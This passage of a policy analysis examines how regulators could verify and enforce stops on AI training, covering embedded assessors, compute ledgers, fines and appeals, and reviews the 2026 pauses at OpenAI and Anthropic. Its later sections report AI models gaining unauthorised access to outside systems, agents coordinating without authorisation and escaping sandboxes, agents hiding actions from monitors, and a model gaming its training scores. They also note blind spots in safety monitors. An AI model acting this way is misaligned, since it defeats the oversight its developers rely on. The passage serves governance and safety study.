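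Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and credits OpenAI with acting voluntarily, but concludes that the company has not met Altman's commitment. That is a fair judgement of the first phase. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's researchers and whose role he compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may help make the models safer, but it would be a poor choice for checking whether OpenAI had obeyed a stop order.

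None of these assessors has the job of accounting for all of a company's chips. These arrangements show that outsiders can work inside an AI company, but they have not yet been used to test whether an embedded team could verify a stop.

### What audit laws and the White House accord add

Illinois SB 315 requires large AI developers to undergo independent audits, so outside scrutiny no longer depends on a developer's invitation. California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of auditors. A registry could help a regulator find a qualified auditor, but it would not by itself oblige a company to open its records.

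The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks the assessments plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's pledge, which suggests that the accord leaves much to the companies' discretion.

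None of the three appears to require monitoring of computing use. An auditor reviewing a company's safety procedures might look at computing records, but could also finish the audit without counting any chips. To support a stop order, an audit law would need to require a compute ledger, give the auditor the raw logs and send the findings to an official who can act on them.

Amodei's proposals for federal law would go further than the accord. They include mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. He also considers a legal limit on the computing that companies devote to making AI more capable, which would require the government to check how they use their chips. But he prefers his proposal to block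 dangerous models, which would not necessarily require such checks.

### Secrets, security, expense and power

AI companies fear that evaluators could carry proprietary information to a rival. The concern is reasonable, especially since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, though a cooling-off period that is too long would discourage good researchers from becoming inspectors. A regulator could add penalties for leaks.

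Monitoring data can also help an attacker, for example by showing where a company keeps its model weights or which safeguards recently failed. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Still, a monitor needs security comparable to that of the companies it inspects, and a small nonprofit may struggle to provide it.

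The expense seems manageable for a large developer. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, Northmere's 20,000 chips provide about $350 million of computing a year. Twenty full-time inspectors at an assumed $400,000 each would cost $8 million, a little over 2% of that. Finding the inspectors may be harder than paying them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about a general audit, but six people could do much more if they only had to check one stopped project.

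Concentrated power is the hardest risk to reduce. A monitor that sees inside every leading developer could favour one of them or use its findings to influence policy. Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to burden its competitors. UA.News cites a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. His argument offers some reassurance about how the rules are written, but much less about inspections, which happen largely in private. IFP requires that its own proposals not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused.

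One safeguard, besides a quick outside appeal, is to separate the inspectors from the official who issues the stop order. Using two monitoring organisations would also help, since each could check a sample of the other's work, but more people would then see the company's secrets.

### Checks that reveal less

Restricted access partly addresses the concern about secrets. If inspectors work only on devices that stay in the building, as METR and Redwood did, they cannot easily take files away. But the company may be able to see which files they open. Under a stop order, a request for one engineer's code could reveal to the company which project the inspectors suspect. It would be safer to copy all the relevant records into a sealed store on the company's premises at the start and let the inspectors search it in private.

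Other checks give the inspector an answer without revealing the underlying material. For example, to check whether a job on Northmere's chips used Heron-2, a computer that both sides trust can calculate the hash of the model file, compare it with the registered hash and report only "match" or "no match". The inspector never receives the weights. The re-running schemes described earlier apply the same idea to whole jobs.

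These methods require trust in the equipment instead of the inspector, because a rigged computer could report a match every time. Both sides therefore need to examine the machine before either relies on it. IFP recommends building shared hardware testbeds and one fully verifiable data centre, where companies and governments could try the technology before they need it to settle a dispute.

This kind of check works much better for narrow questions than for open ones. A machine can confirm that two files are identical without revealing either, but a person has to read the notes and messages to judge whether an experiment was preparation for Heron-3. Enforcing a stop order will probably require automated checks for most of the computing and a few trusted people with wide access to the rest.

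Clause 9 of the model order could then include the following terms:

*The Authority shall choose the assessor and recover the cost from Northmere. The assessor shall have no other business with Northmere and shall receive original records, not summaries. The assessor shall repeat any test that Northmere failed and report in full to the Authority without Northmere's approval. Northmere may ask the Authority to remove trade secrets from the public version, which shall state what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.*

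## Acting on signs of a breach and deciding when work may resume

Suppose the assessor at Northmere reports 403,200 unexplained GPU-hours in the latest fortnight, and the power meters show that the chips were busy. This is a sign of a breach, but Northmere may have an innocent explanation. The Authority has to investigate without giving anyone time to delete evidence, and decide whether the chips may keep running in the meantime.

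### From an anomaly to a finding

Before asking any questions, the Authority should copy the records for the period to storage that Northmere cannot alter. H.R. 9917, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require preservation too late for this purpose, because a company would have to preserve weights and telemetry only after DHS had determined that an incident occurred and issued an emergency order. Until then, DHS would have to rely on subpoenas.

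The next step is a written request with a deadline. *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, on information requests, requires the European Commission to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information it wants and the deadline. A request to Northmere should also be limited to which jobs ran on specific racks during specific hours, who submitted them, and what files they saved. Northmere should already have those records, so 24 hours is enough. It may need longer to explain why the ledger was wrong.

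Many anomalies will probably have ordinary causes. A scheduler can crash and lose its entries, or a permitted job can end up in the wrong category. Technicians also test new servers by running them at full load, which can draw as much power as training does. The inspector can check each explanation. A crash usually leaves error messages on other machines, a load test does not save a trained model, and a permitted job should give its declared result when the inspector re-runs it. If an explanation covers only 300,000 of the 403,200 hours, the other 103,200 remain unexplained.

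If hours remain unexplained, the inspectors visit the racks, search the storage for new model files and interview the people who had access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission investigates providers of general-purpose AI models. During an evaluation, the Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that employees have. It can also require the provider to disable logging that would record what the evaluators look at, so that the provider cannot work out what the evaluators suspect. Under a stop order, only the inspectors' own activity should go unlogged, because staff could otherwise do forbidden work while the logs were off.

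The Authority then issues a written finding that states what ran, when, how much computing it used and who authorised it. Sometimes the records will be too poor to support any finding, and without a rule for that case a company could gain by losing its records. The European Commission's *Article 101* has a useful rule that lets the Commission fine a provider for supplying incomplete or misleading information or for withholding access to a model, so the Commission does not have to prove what the missing evidence would have shown.

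### A deadline with a default action

An investigation can take longer than the breach. The European Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. In 21 days, the 1,200 chips that the unexplained hours represent could perform about 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly nine times the model order's limit on other training.

OpenAI adopted a much faster rule for its own research in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.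 If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are to pause the activity.

The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more advanced model, it covers all inference with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored inference.

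This system watches for model behavior such as data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, not for compliance with a stop order, so a forbidden training run could continue without an alert if the model behaved well. The model's written reasoning is also uncertain evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including some by Anthropic scientists, in which such reasoning did not always reflect a model's actual goals. OpenAI's own staff judge the alerts, and no outsider can make them pause.

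The default action is still worth copying, because it responds to doubt with a pause instead of a longer discussion. The Authority could give Northmere 24 hours to account for the unexplained chips and require it to suspend the jobs running on them if it cannot. At the assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, idling 1,200 chips for a day costs $57,600. If one suspicion in eleven proved correct, which is the better of the two rates calculated earlier for flagged jobs, the idle chip time would cost about $630,000 for each real breach interrupted. That seems a reasonable price if the forbidden work is dangerous enough to justify a stop order.

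EU law has a slower version of this power. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case that could lead to a fine, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. The regulation's example is keeping a model off the market, which would do little to stop a training run.

### Matching the response to the breach

A bookkeeping error and a secret training run both breach the order, but they call for different responses.

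| What the Authority finds | Suitable response | Effect on lawful work |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing log entries, but no forbidden work | Correction by a deadline, then extra audits | Very little |
| A small forbidden job started by mistake | End the job, lock away its results, withdraw the project's access | Very little |
| Repeated violations or hours that stay unexplained | Reduce the number of chips the company may use | Slower service and research |
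| A large run that managers knew about | Suspend the cluster or site, and impose a fine | An outage for everyone who uses it |
| Refusal to obey | Daily fines and a court order, including orders to suppliers | Depends on what the suppliers switch off |

H.R. 9917 includes a correction period that would suit only the first row. A minor violation, or one caused by a technical defect, does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is sensible for a faulty log. But if a software fault restarted a forbidden run, the company could argue that it had 30 days to fix the fault. In that time, 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP. A stop order should allow time to correct records but require the company to end any forbidden job at once.

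Most of these measures depend on the company's cooperation. According to Anadolu Agency, H.R. 9917 would leave the company to carry out the order and would not give DHS direct access to its servers. If the company refused, DHS could ask the Attorney General to sue, even over a violation that had not yet happened. A court could then presumably order a cloud operator or landlord to cut off the machines.

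Cutting off computing can hurt people who have done nothing wrong, because a cluster shares its power, network and storage among many users. If the Authority closed Northmere's whole site to stop 1,200 chips, it would also stop the 17,400 chips doing permitted work in the example ledger. The lost computing would be worth about $835,000 a day, not counting the losses of customers who rely on Heron-2. On a rented cluster, the other users might be universities or hospitals with no connection to Northmere. A sudden shutdown can also destroy any work a job has done since its last save.

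The Authority can avoid much of this damage by having the scheduler reject the project's jobs or by disconnecting only particular racks. These narrower measures rely more on the company's own software, so inspectors need to confirm that they worked. Disconnecting a rack is easier to confirm than blocking an account, because staff may have other accounts.

If a wider shutdown is unavoidable, users need warning and a backup service. H.R. 9917 would require the company to tell users, where practicable, about the order and its possible effects on them. When writing the rules, DHS would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether customers could move to a backup system. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the same concern about business customers. Northmere's customers already use the older model, so the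 Authority has a good reason to leave the chips that serve it running.

### Fines on paper

H.R. 9917 would set a maximum fine of $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for a breach of its emergency provisions. DHS would first have to give notice and offer a hearing, then consider whether the company acted in good faith and whether it reported the violation itself. A Senate bill, S. 2938, would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for developers that break its evaluation rules.

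Neither bill is law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that binding rules will be hard to pass even after Democrats take control of Congress.

EU law already allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include refusing to carry out a measure requested under *Article 93* of the AI Act, such as withdrawing a model from the market. The Act has limited reach over research before release, so a secret training run might not be punishable at all.

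For a company with $40 billion in turnover the previous year, the European maximum of 3% is $1.2 billion. A fine under H.R. 9917 would take 60 days to reach that sum at the higher rate and 600 days at the lower rate. The European maximum is therefore much heavier for a short breach by a large company, but a daily fine keeps growing, which gives the company a reason to stop.

A cap based on last year's turnover is also low for a fast-growing company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Three per cent of the 2025 figure is about $138 million, less than one day's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the Commission waited until 2027 and used 2026 revenue, the cap would be at least $1 billion. It could wait, because it has five years after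 the conduct ends to impose a fine, and longer if an investigation interrupts that period. But a fine that is a year away may do little to deter a company that is deciding whether to breach an order now.

### Whether the fines would deter

In the simplest model of deterrence, a company obeys if

**probability of detection × penalty > gain from continuing**

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) implies revenue of $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, so the $20 million fine would equal about 18% of daily revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports a more recent pace of about $50 billion a year, which lowers the share to 15%. If the gain from a breach equaled revenue, the fine would not deter OpenAI even if detection were certain.

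But revenue is only a rough stand-in for the gain, which is the extra profit that the forbidden work brings. No published figure measures that profit. Most revenue comes from models already on sale, which the company could usually keep selling under a stop order. Revenue also doesn't subtract costs, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter.

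Suppose a company with $40 billion in annual revenue secretly continues a run for 30 days, releases a better model a month earlier and earns 10% more that month. Its extra revenue is about $330 million, and the maximum fine at the emergency rate is $600 million. The fine deters the company only if it thinks the chance of having to pay is above about 56%. If half the extra revenue goes on costs, that threshold falls to 28%. At the lower rate, the maximum fine is $60 million, which would not deter the company in either case.

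The probability in the formula should be the chance of actually paying the fine. If there is a 70% chance that inspectors notice the breach, an 80% chance that they can then prove it and a 90% chance that the fine survives an appeal, the overall chance is only about 50%. DHS could also impose less than the maximum.

The gain may also be much larger than a month's extra sales. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a breakthrough raised that valuation by 1%, the owners would gain $12.5 billion, equal to 625 days of the $20 million daily fine. But a company caught cheating could also lose customers, staff and investors, and the formula includes those losses only if they count as part of the penalty.

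Fines of this size could therefore deter a routine breach, but they look too small if managers believe that a few weeks of training could decide a race with their competitors. One remedy is to raise the fines. Another is to forbid the company to use or release any model it trained in breach of the order, or anything derived from that model. Staff would keep what they had learned, but the company would have no finished model to sell. Personal penalties for executives who sign false statements, such as prison sentences, would also help because they would fall on the executives rather than on shareholders.

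### Lifting the order

The order should set conditions for resuming work that an outsider can test. If it requires only "adequate safeguards", the two sides may disagree about what is adequate. It could instead require the monitoring system to detect at least 95 of 100 staged escape attempts chosen by the assessor, which both sides can measure. The company may then prepare for that test and neglect other faults, so the assessor should keep some of the attempts secret and change them each time.

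The evidence should show that the company has corrected the original fault and obeyed the order. A company that repaired its safeguards while secretly training the model meets only the first requirement. If the Authority found a breach, Northmere should also have to identify every model and method that came from the forbidden work. Otherwise the company would resume from a better position than if it had obeyed.

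The model order lets the Authority decide when work may resume, because Northmere loses money every day it waits and so is biased toward restarting too early. The Authority has the opposite bias, though, because the public will blame it for an accident after a restart but may never notice the harm from a needless delay. It should therefore have to give written reasons for refusing and say which condition the company has not met.

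Resumption can proceed in stages, so that a mistake shows up while the run is still small. OpenAI checked research workloads one at a time after the July incident and gave priority to safety work when it moved them into more secure systems. For Heron-3, the stages could be:

1. The assessor checks the saved model's hash, the changes to the code and the repairs.
2. Northmere trains on 1,000 chips for a week while inspectors re-run samples of the work. This would use about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2.4% of a run of 10²⁵.
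3. Northmere returns to 10,000 chips, with the ledger and unannounced inspections continuing until the run ends.

The Authority should be able to stop the work again without starting a new case. The Commission has a similar power under the EU rules. It can make a company's promises binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can later reopen a closed case that could have led to a fine if the company breaks those promises, if the decision to close the case was based on misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

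### Appeals and the cost of a mistake

H.R. 9917 gives a company 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an emergency order and 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. Two days is little time to work out what happened on thousands of chips, so the company might have to request reconsideration before it understands the incident.

The EU procedure for fines is more careful. The provider receives the documents the Commission relies on, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the evidence under confidentiality terms. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the Act's statement that the EU's Court of Justice can review all decisions the Commission makes under the Act. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and the possibility of an increase may discourage weak appeals.

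A stop order needs both speeds: a quick outside review for an emergency hold and a full hearing for a fine.

A mistaken order can be expensive. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about $49 million a day. An order that wrongly idled all of its computing would waste much of that daily spending and interrupt about $90 million a day in revenue. It could also halt the safety research the company needed to satisfy the order.

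Even a justified order can do harm if it lasts too long. Competitors who are not under the order catch up, researchers leave, and a company with no clear way to resume has more reason to cheat.

An expiry date limits this damage. A hold based on suspicion could end after seven days unless the Authority showed the reviewer new evidence, and the Authority could review a full stop order every 90 days. But Northmere could withhold records until a hold expired, so the seven-day count should pause whenever the company is late with an answer. If the Authority was wrong, it should compensate the company and the other users of the cluster.

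## Judging the AI training pauses of 2026

The AI training pauses of 2026 were voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to halt, and neither needed permission to restart. The pauses therefore show what outsiders could check without an enforcement system, but they do not test the enforcement steps in the Northmere example.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately paused some inference in its research clusters. The pause applied to frontier models in runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. In its 18 August statement, OpenAI gave the length of the RL pause but not the dates.

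At that point OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned RL run while it studied how models behaved in smaller ones. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had also put many jobs involving Astra on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, because it thought the model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety policy. Fortune reports that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. But OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached that level, and NIH's condition for EcoHealth had the same weakness.

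The US government knew about part of this in advance. A White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration. But the notice concerned a delayed release and would not have helped anyone check what OpenAI's chips were doing.

Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. The investigation of the break-in also needed computing, which experts told Fortune had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At the assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the higher figure would buy 7.5 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the 10²⁵ FLOP training run in the earlier example required. Steady electricity use would therefore not have shown that OpenAI had broken the pause.

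OpenAI's next pause followed an incident in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September. Some reports wrongly date the incident to 2 September.

OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The company said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, although in their earlier pilot METR and Redwood had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions. If the agents in the escape tests ran on frontier models, some frontier inference continued during a pause that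 was supposed to stop it. OpenAI had a good reason to run the tests, but a stop order would have to list such tests as permitted work, or an inspector could mistake them for a breach.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times, 22 days after it happened. An outsider who detected a large RL run in early October could have accused the company of breaking a pause it had already lifted. Announcing the restart on the same day would have avoided that problem with almost no downside.

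### Anthropic's paused training environments

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a narrower halt. Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks because its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An RL environment is a set of tasks together with the program that scores the model's attempts.

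Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review, and others pending a better version of the program that detects escape attempts.

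*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as covering the training of unreleased models, which is broader than what Anthropic announced. A training run can draw on many environments, so a company can remove the risky ones and continue with the rest on the same chips, and total computing use might not change. To check the pause, an inspector would need a list of the suspended environments and a log of which environments each run used.

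Anthropic's pause also seems to have gone unnoticed while it was happening. It lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of August, so it was probably under way when Axios published *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) on 19 August. The article named only OpenAI as pausing work, and reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

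Anthropic's post also disclosed two earlier interruptions. In February the company discarded three days of RL training on its Mythos Preview model and resumed from an earlier saved version, because the model had learned to game its scores. A compute ledger would correctly count those three days, though they contributed nothing to the finished model. In April Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments. Computing records could have looked normal throughout, because the freeze applied to changes in the environments.

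### The November delay and the 14-day rule

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the relevant passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei's main reasons were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The company reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

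The delay applies to one training run and does not stop Anthropic from developing AI in general. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

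The table compares all these measures. As far as the public record shows, neither company released chip logs or an outside count of its computing for any of them.

| Measure | What stopped | What continued | Who decided on resumption | What outsiders had as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks before 18 August | RL on its latest models intended for release | Smaller runs, other research, products | OpenAI | Company statement |
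| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | OpenAI | Company statement |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | RL and internal inference of frontier models | Escape tests with AI agents | OpenAI | Company statement, three weeks after the restart |
| Anthropic, several weeks before 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Other RL environments, as far as the statement indicates | Anthropic | Company statement, after most RL had resumed |
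| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Research and existing products | Anthropic | Amodei's essay and the share prospectus |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | Alignment, security and safety research | Nobody, since the period simply expires | Amodei's essay |

### Could anyone outside see the delay?

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and it alone decides when its security is good enough. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its chips for the later stages of training, which would make the "delay" a normal part of its schedule.

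The announced dates do little to settle this. A move from November to January could be from 32 days (30 November to 1 January) to 91 days (1 November to 31 January). Amodei's "at least six weeks" raises the minimum to 42 days, but leaves a range of seven weeks.

Tech Trenches is right about the public, but its claim about outsiders may be too absolute. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and the company had decided on the delay by 26 October, so they could have come across the original schedule. But their job was to measure how fast the company's research was moving, and their access was limited. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised.

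Anthropic's cloud suppliers may also be able to see when pretraining starts, since they run many of the machines and large pretraining runs are comparatively easy to recognise. However, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out that Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders and resellers as well as its suppliers. They have little reason to publish evidence against Anthropic.

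Anthropic's cloud bills would not help much either. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion over several years "regardless of actual usage". Since Anthropic would owe the money even for idle chips, it has a strong reason to fill them with other work. An auditor would need the suppliers' records of what the chips did.

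The originally planned date is harder to verify than the start of pretraining, because a plan leaves no trace in a data centre. Anthropic could have given an outside evaluator a dated copy of its training schedule before deciding to delay. That would not prove Anthropic had intended to follow the schedule, since a company could write an unrealistically early date and later claim credit for missing it. But the evaluator could compare the schedule with chip reservations and staff plans made at the same time, which would be much harder to fake.

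Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post replied that someone would blow the whistle if the delay were fake. This is plausible, since Nolan reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development. Some of them would probably object to a fake pause. But an employee would first have to find out that the pause was fake, and the law might not protect someone who reported that a company had broken a voluntary pause.

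### What the prospectus adds

Anthropic had mentioned a delay before Amodei's essay, in the prospectus for its share sale. Investors can sue under US securities law if a prospectus contains a materially false statement. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote in the version filed on 26 October that it "recently" chose to delay pretraining a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the passage similarly.

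Tech Trenches is sceptical of Anthropic's motives but, given the legal risk, believes that there was some delay. The filing date supports that view. Anthropic disclosed the delay five weeks before the essay and before the original start month had begun, so it did not invent the delay afterwards to support Amodei's argument.

The prospectus, however, is much less specific than the essay. The quoted passage gives no original date, new date or model name. It says "more than a month" where the essay says "at least six weeks", and it cites the security of the weights but not alignment. The two passages probably describe the same delay, because both concern pretraining a new model and protecting its weights. But Anthropic could start pretraining on a wide range of dates without making the prospectus false.

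The legal liability is also better suited to exposing a hidden delay than a fake one. Investors who bought shares expecting a new model on time could lose money if it arrived late. If Anthropic had secretly started on time, investors might have gained, and would struggle to show a loss unless the discovery made the share price fall. The Securities and Exchange Commission could still act over a false statement, but its main job is to protect investors, not to check whether an AI company has slowed down.

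Anthropic's prospectus shows that delay can be expensive. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic also warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of competitors without similar safety measures. A company in that position has reason not to announce a delay lightly, and to end it early or quietly work around it.

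Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reports, but the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, which forces some funds to buy them.

### Checking the 14-day rule

The 14-day rule is harder to check than the pretraining delay because it depends on what a model is used for. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could distinguish capabilities research from safety research, but the essay does not name anyone to check compliance or promise a log of the jobs that used the model. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

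The start of the 14 days is also unclear. Developers save many versions of a model during training. If the period begins only when training ends, researchers could use a late version for capabilities research before then without breaking the rule as written. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier. Anthropic could make the rule checkable by registering each new model's hash, announcing the day the period starts, and logging every request to any version of the model until the period ends. Dean and Larsen's proposed database would link those requests to the research jobs they started.

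Critics also consider 14 days too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI systems start to improve themselves rapidly. At 14 days each, the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks at most.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, views the rule more favorably. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic followed it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. By contrast, in Lifland's model the six-week pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight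 underestimate.

These results come from a model rather than from measurements, and they compare one postponed run with a rule that applies repeatedly. Still, they suggest a trade-off for enforcement. A large pretraining run is relatively easy to detect, but postponing it may achieve little if the research behind it continues. The waiting period could have a larger effect, but checking compliance requires detailed internal records.

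### Whether a halt reaches automated work

A pause can also fail without any manager intending to break it. In the July incident, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents coordinated with one another without authorisation. Telling staff to stop might not have stopped the agents, and a company that did not know what its agents were doing could announce an incomplete pause in good faith.

The problem is likely to grow as agents do more of the research. Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's own measure, cited by Tech Trenches.

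OpenAI's September pause was better suited to this problem than a pause on training alone, because it also stopped the internal inference that agents need to act. Anthropic's delay in pretraining does not stop inference, so agents can still design experiments, write training code and prepare data for the January run, unless the company has separately told them not to.

Both companies have added controls that can interrupt an agent. Anthropic's new program for its internal security tests blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. But like OpenAI's alerts, it screens for dangerous behaviour, so an agent quietly preparing data for a postponed model would not trigger it. Stopping that work would require something like the model order's clause on AI agents, followed by a search of the logs.

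### No evidence of a breach, and no proof of compliance

No published evidence shows that either company broke a pause. The companies disclosed faults and exceptions that a purely promotional account would probably have left out. Anthropic admitted that some of its reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed RL environments, and OpenAI admitted that its agents had escaped during the September tests. These admissions make the companies' accounts somewhat more believable, but they do not confirm the dates of the pauses or how much computing stopped.

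Outsiders would probably have seen the same thing whether OpenAI kept its 11-day pause or secretly continued training on some of its chips. The lack of outside evidence that it paused is therefore not evidence of a breach, and seeing no sign of cheating is only weak evidence that the company complied. Anthropic's August pause is another reason not to infer much from what outsiders didn't see, because if the company's account is accurate, a real pause attracted no public notice.

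Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step" but that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. In its August post, Anthropic also called for a verifiable way to coordinate pacing.

Anthropic's delay was still in progress as of early December 2026, so the company can still provide better evidence. It could let METR compare the original training schedule with the cluster logs, then publish the planned date, the actual date and whether any other large pretraining run took place in between. Publishing this would reveal few trade secrets and address most of Tech Trenches' objection.
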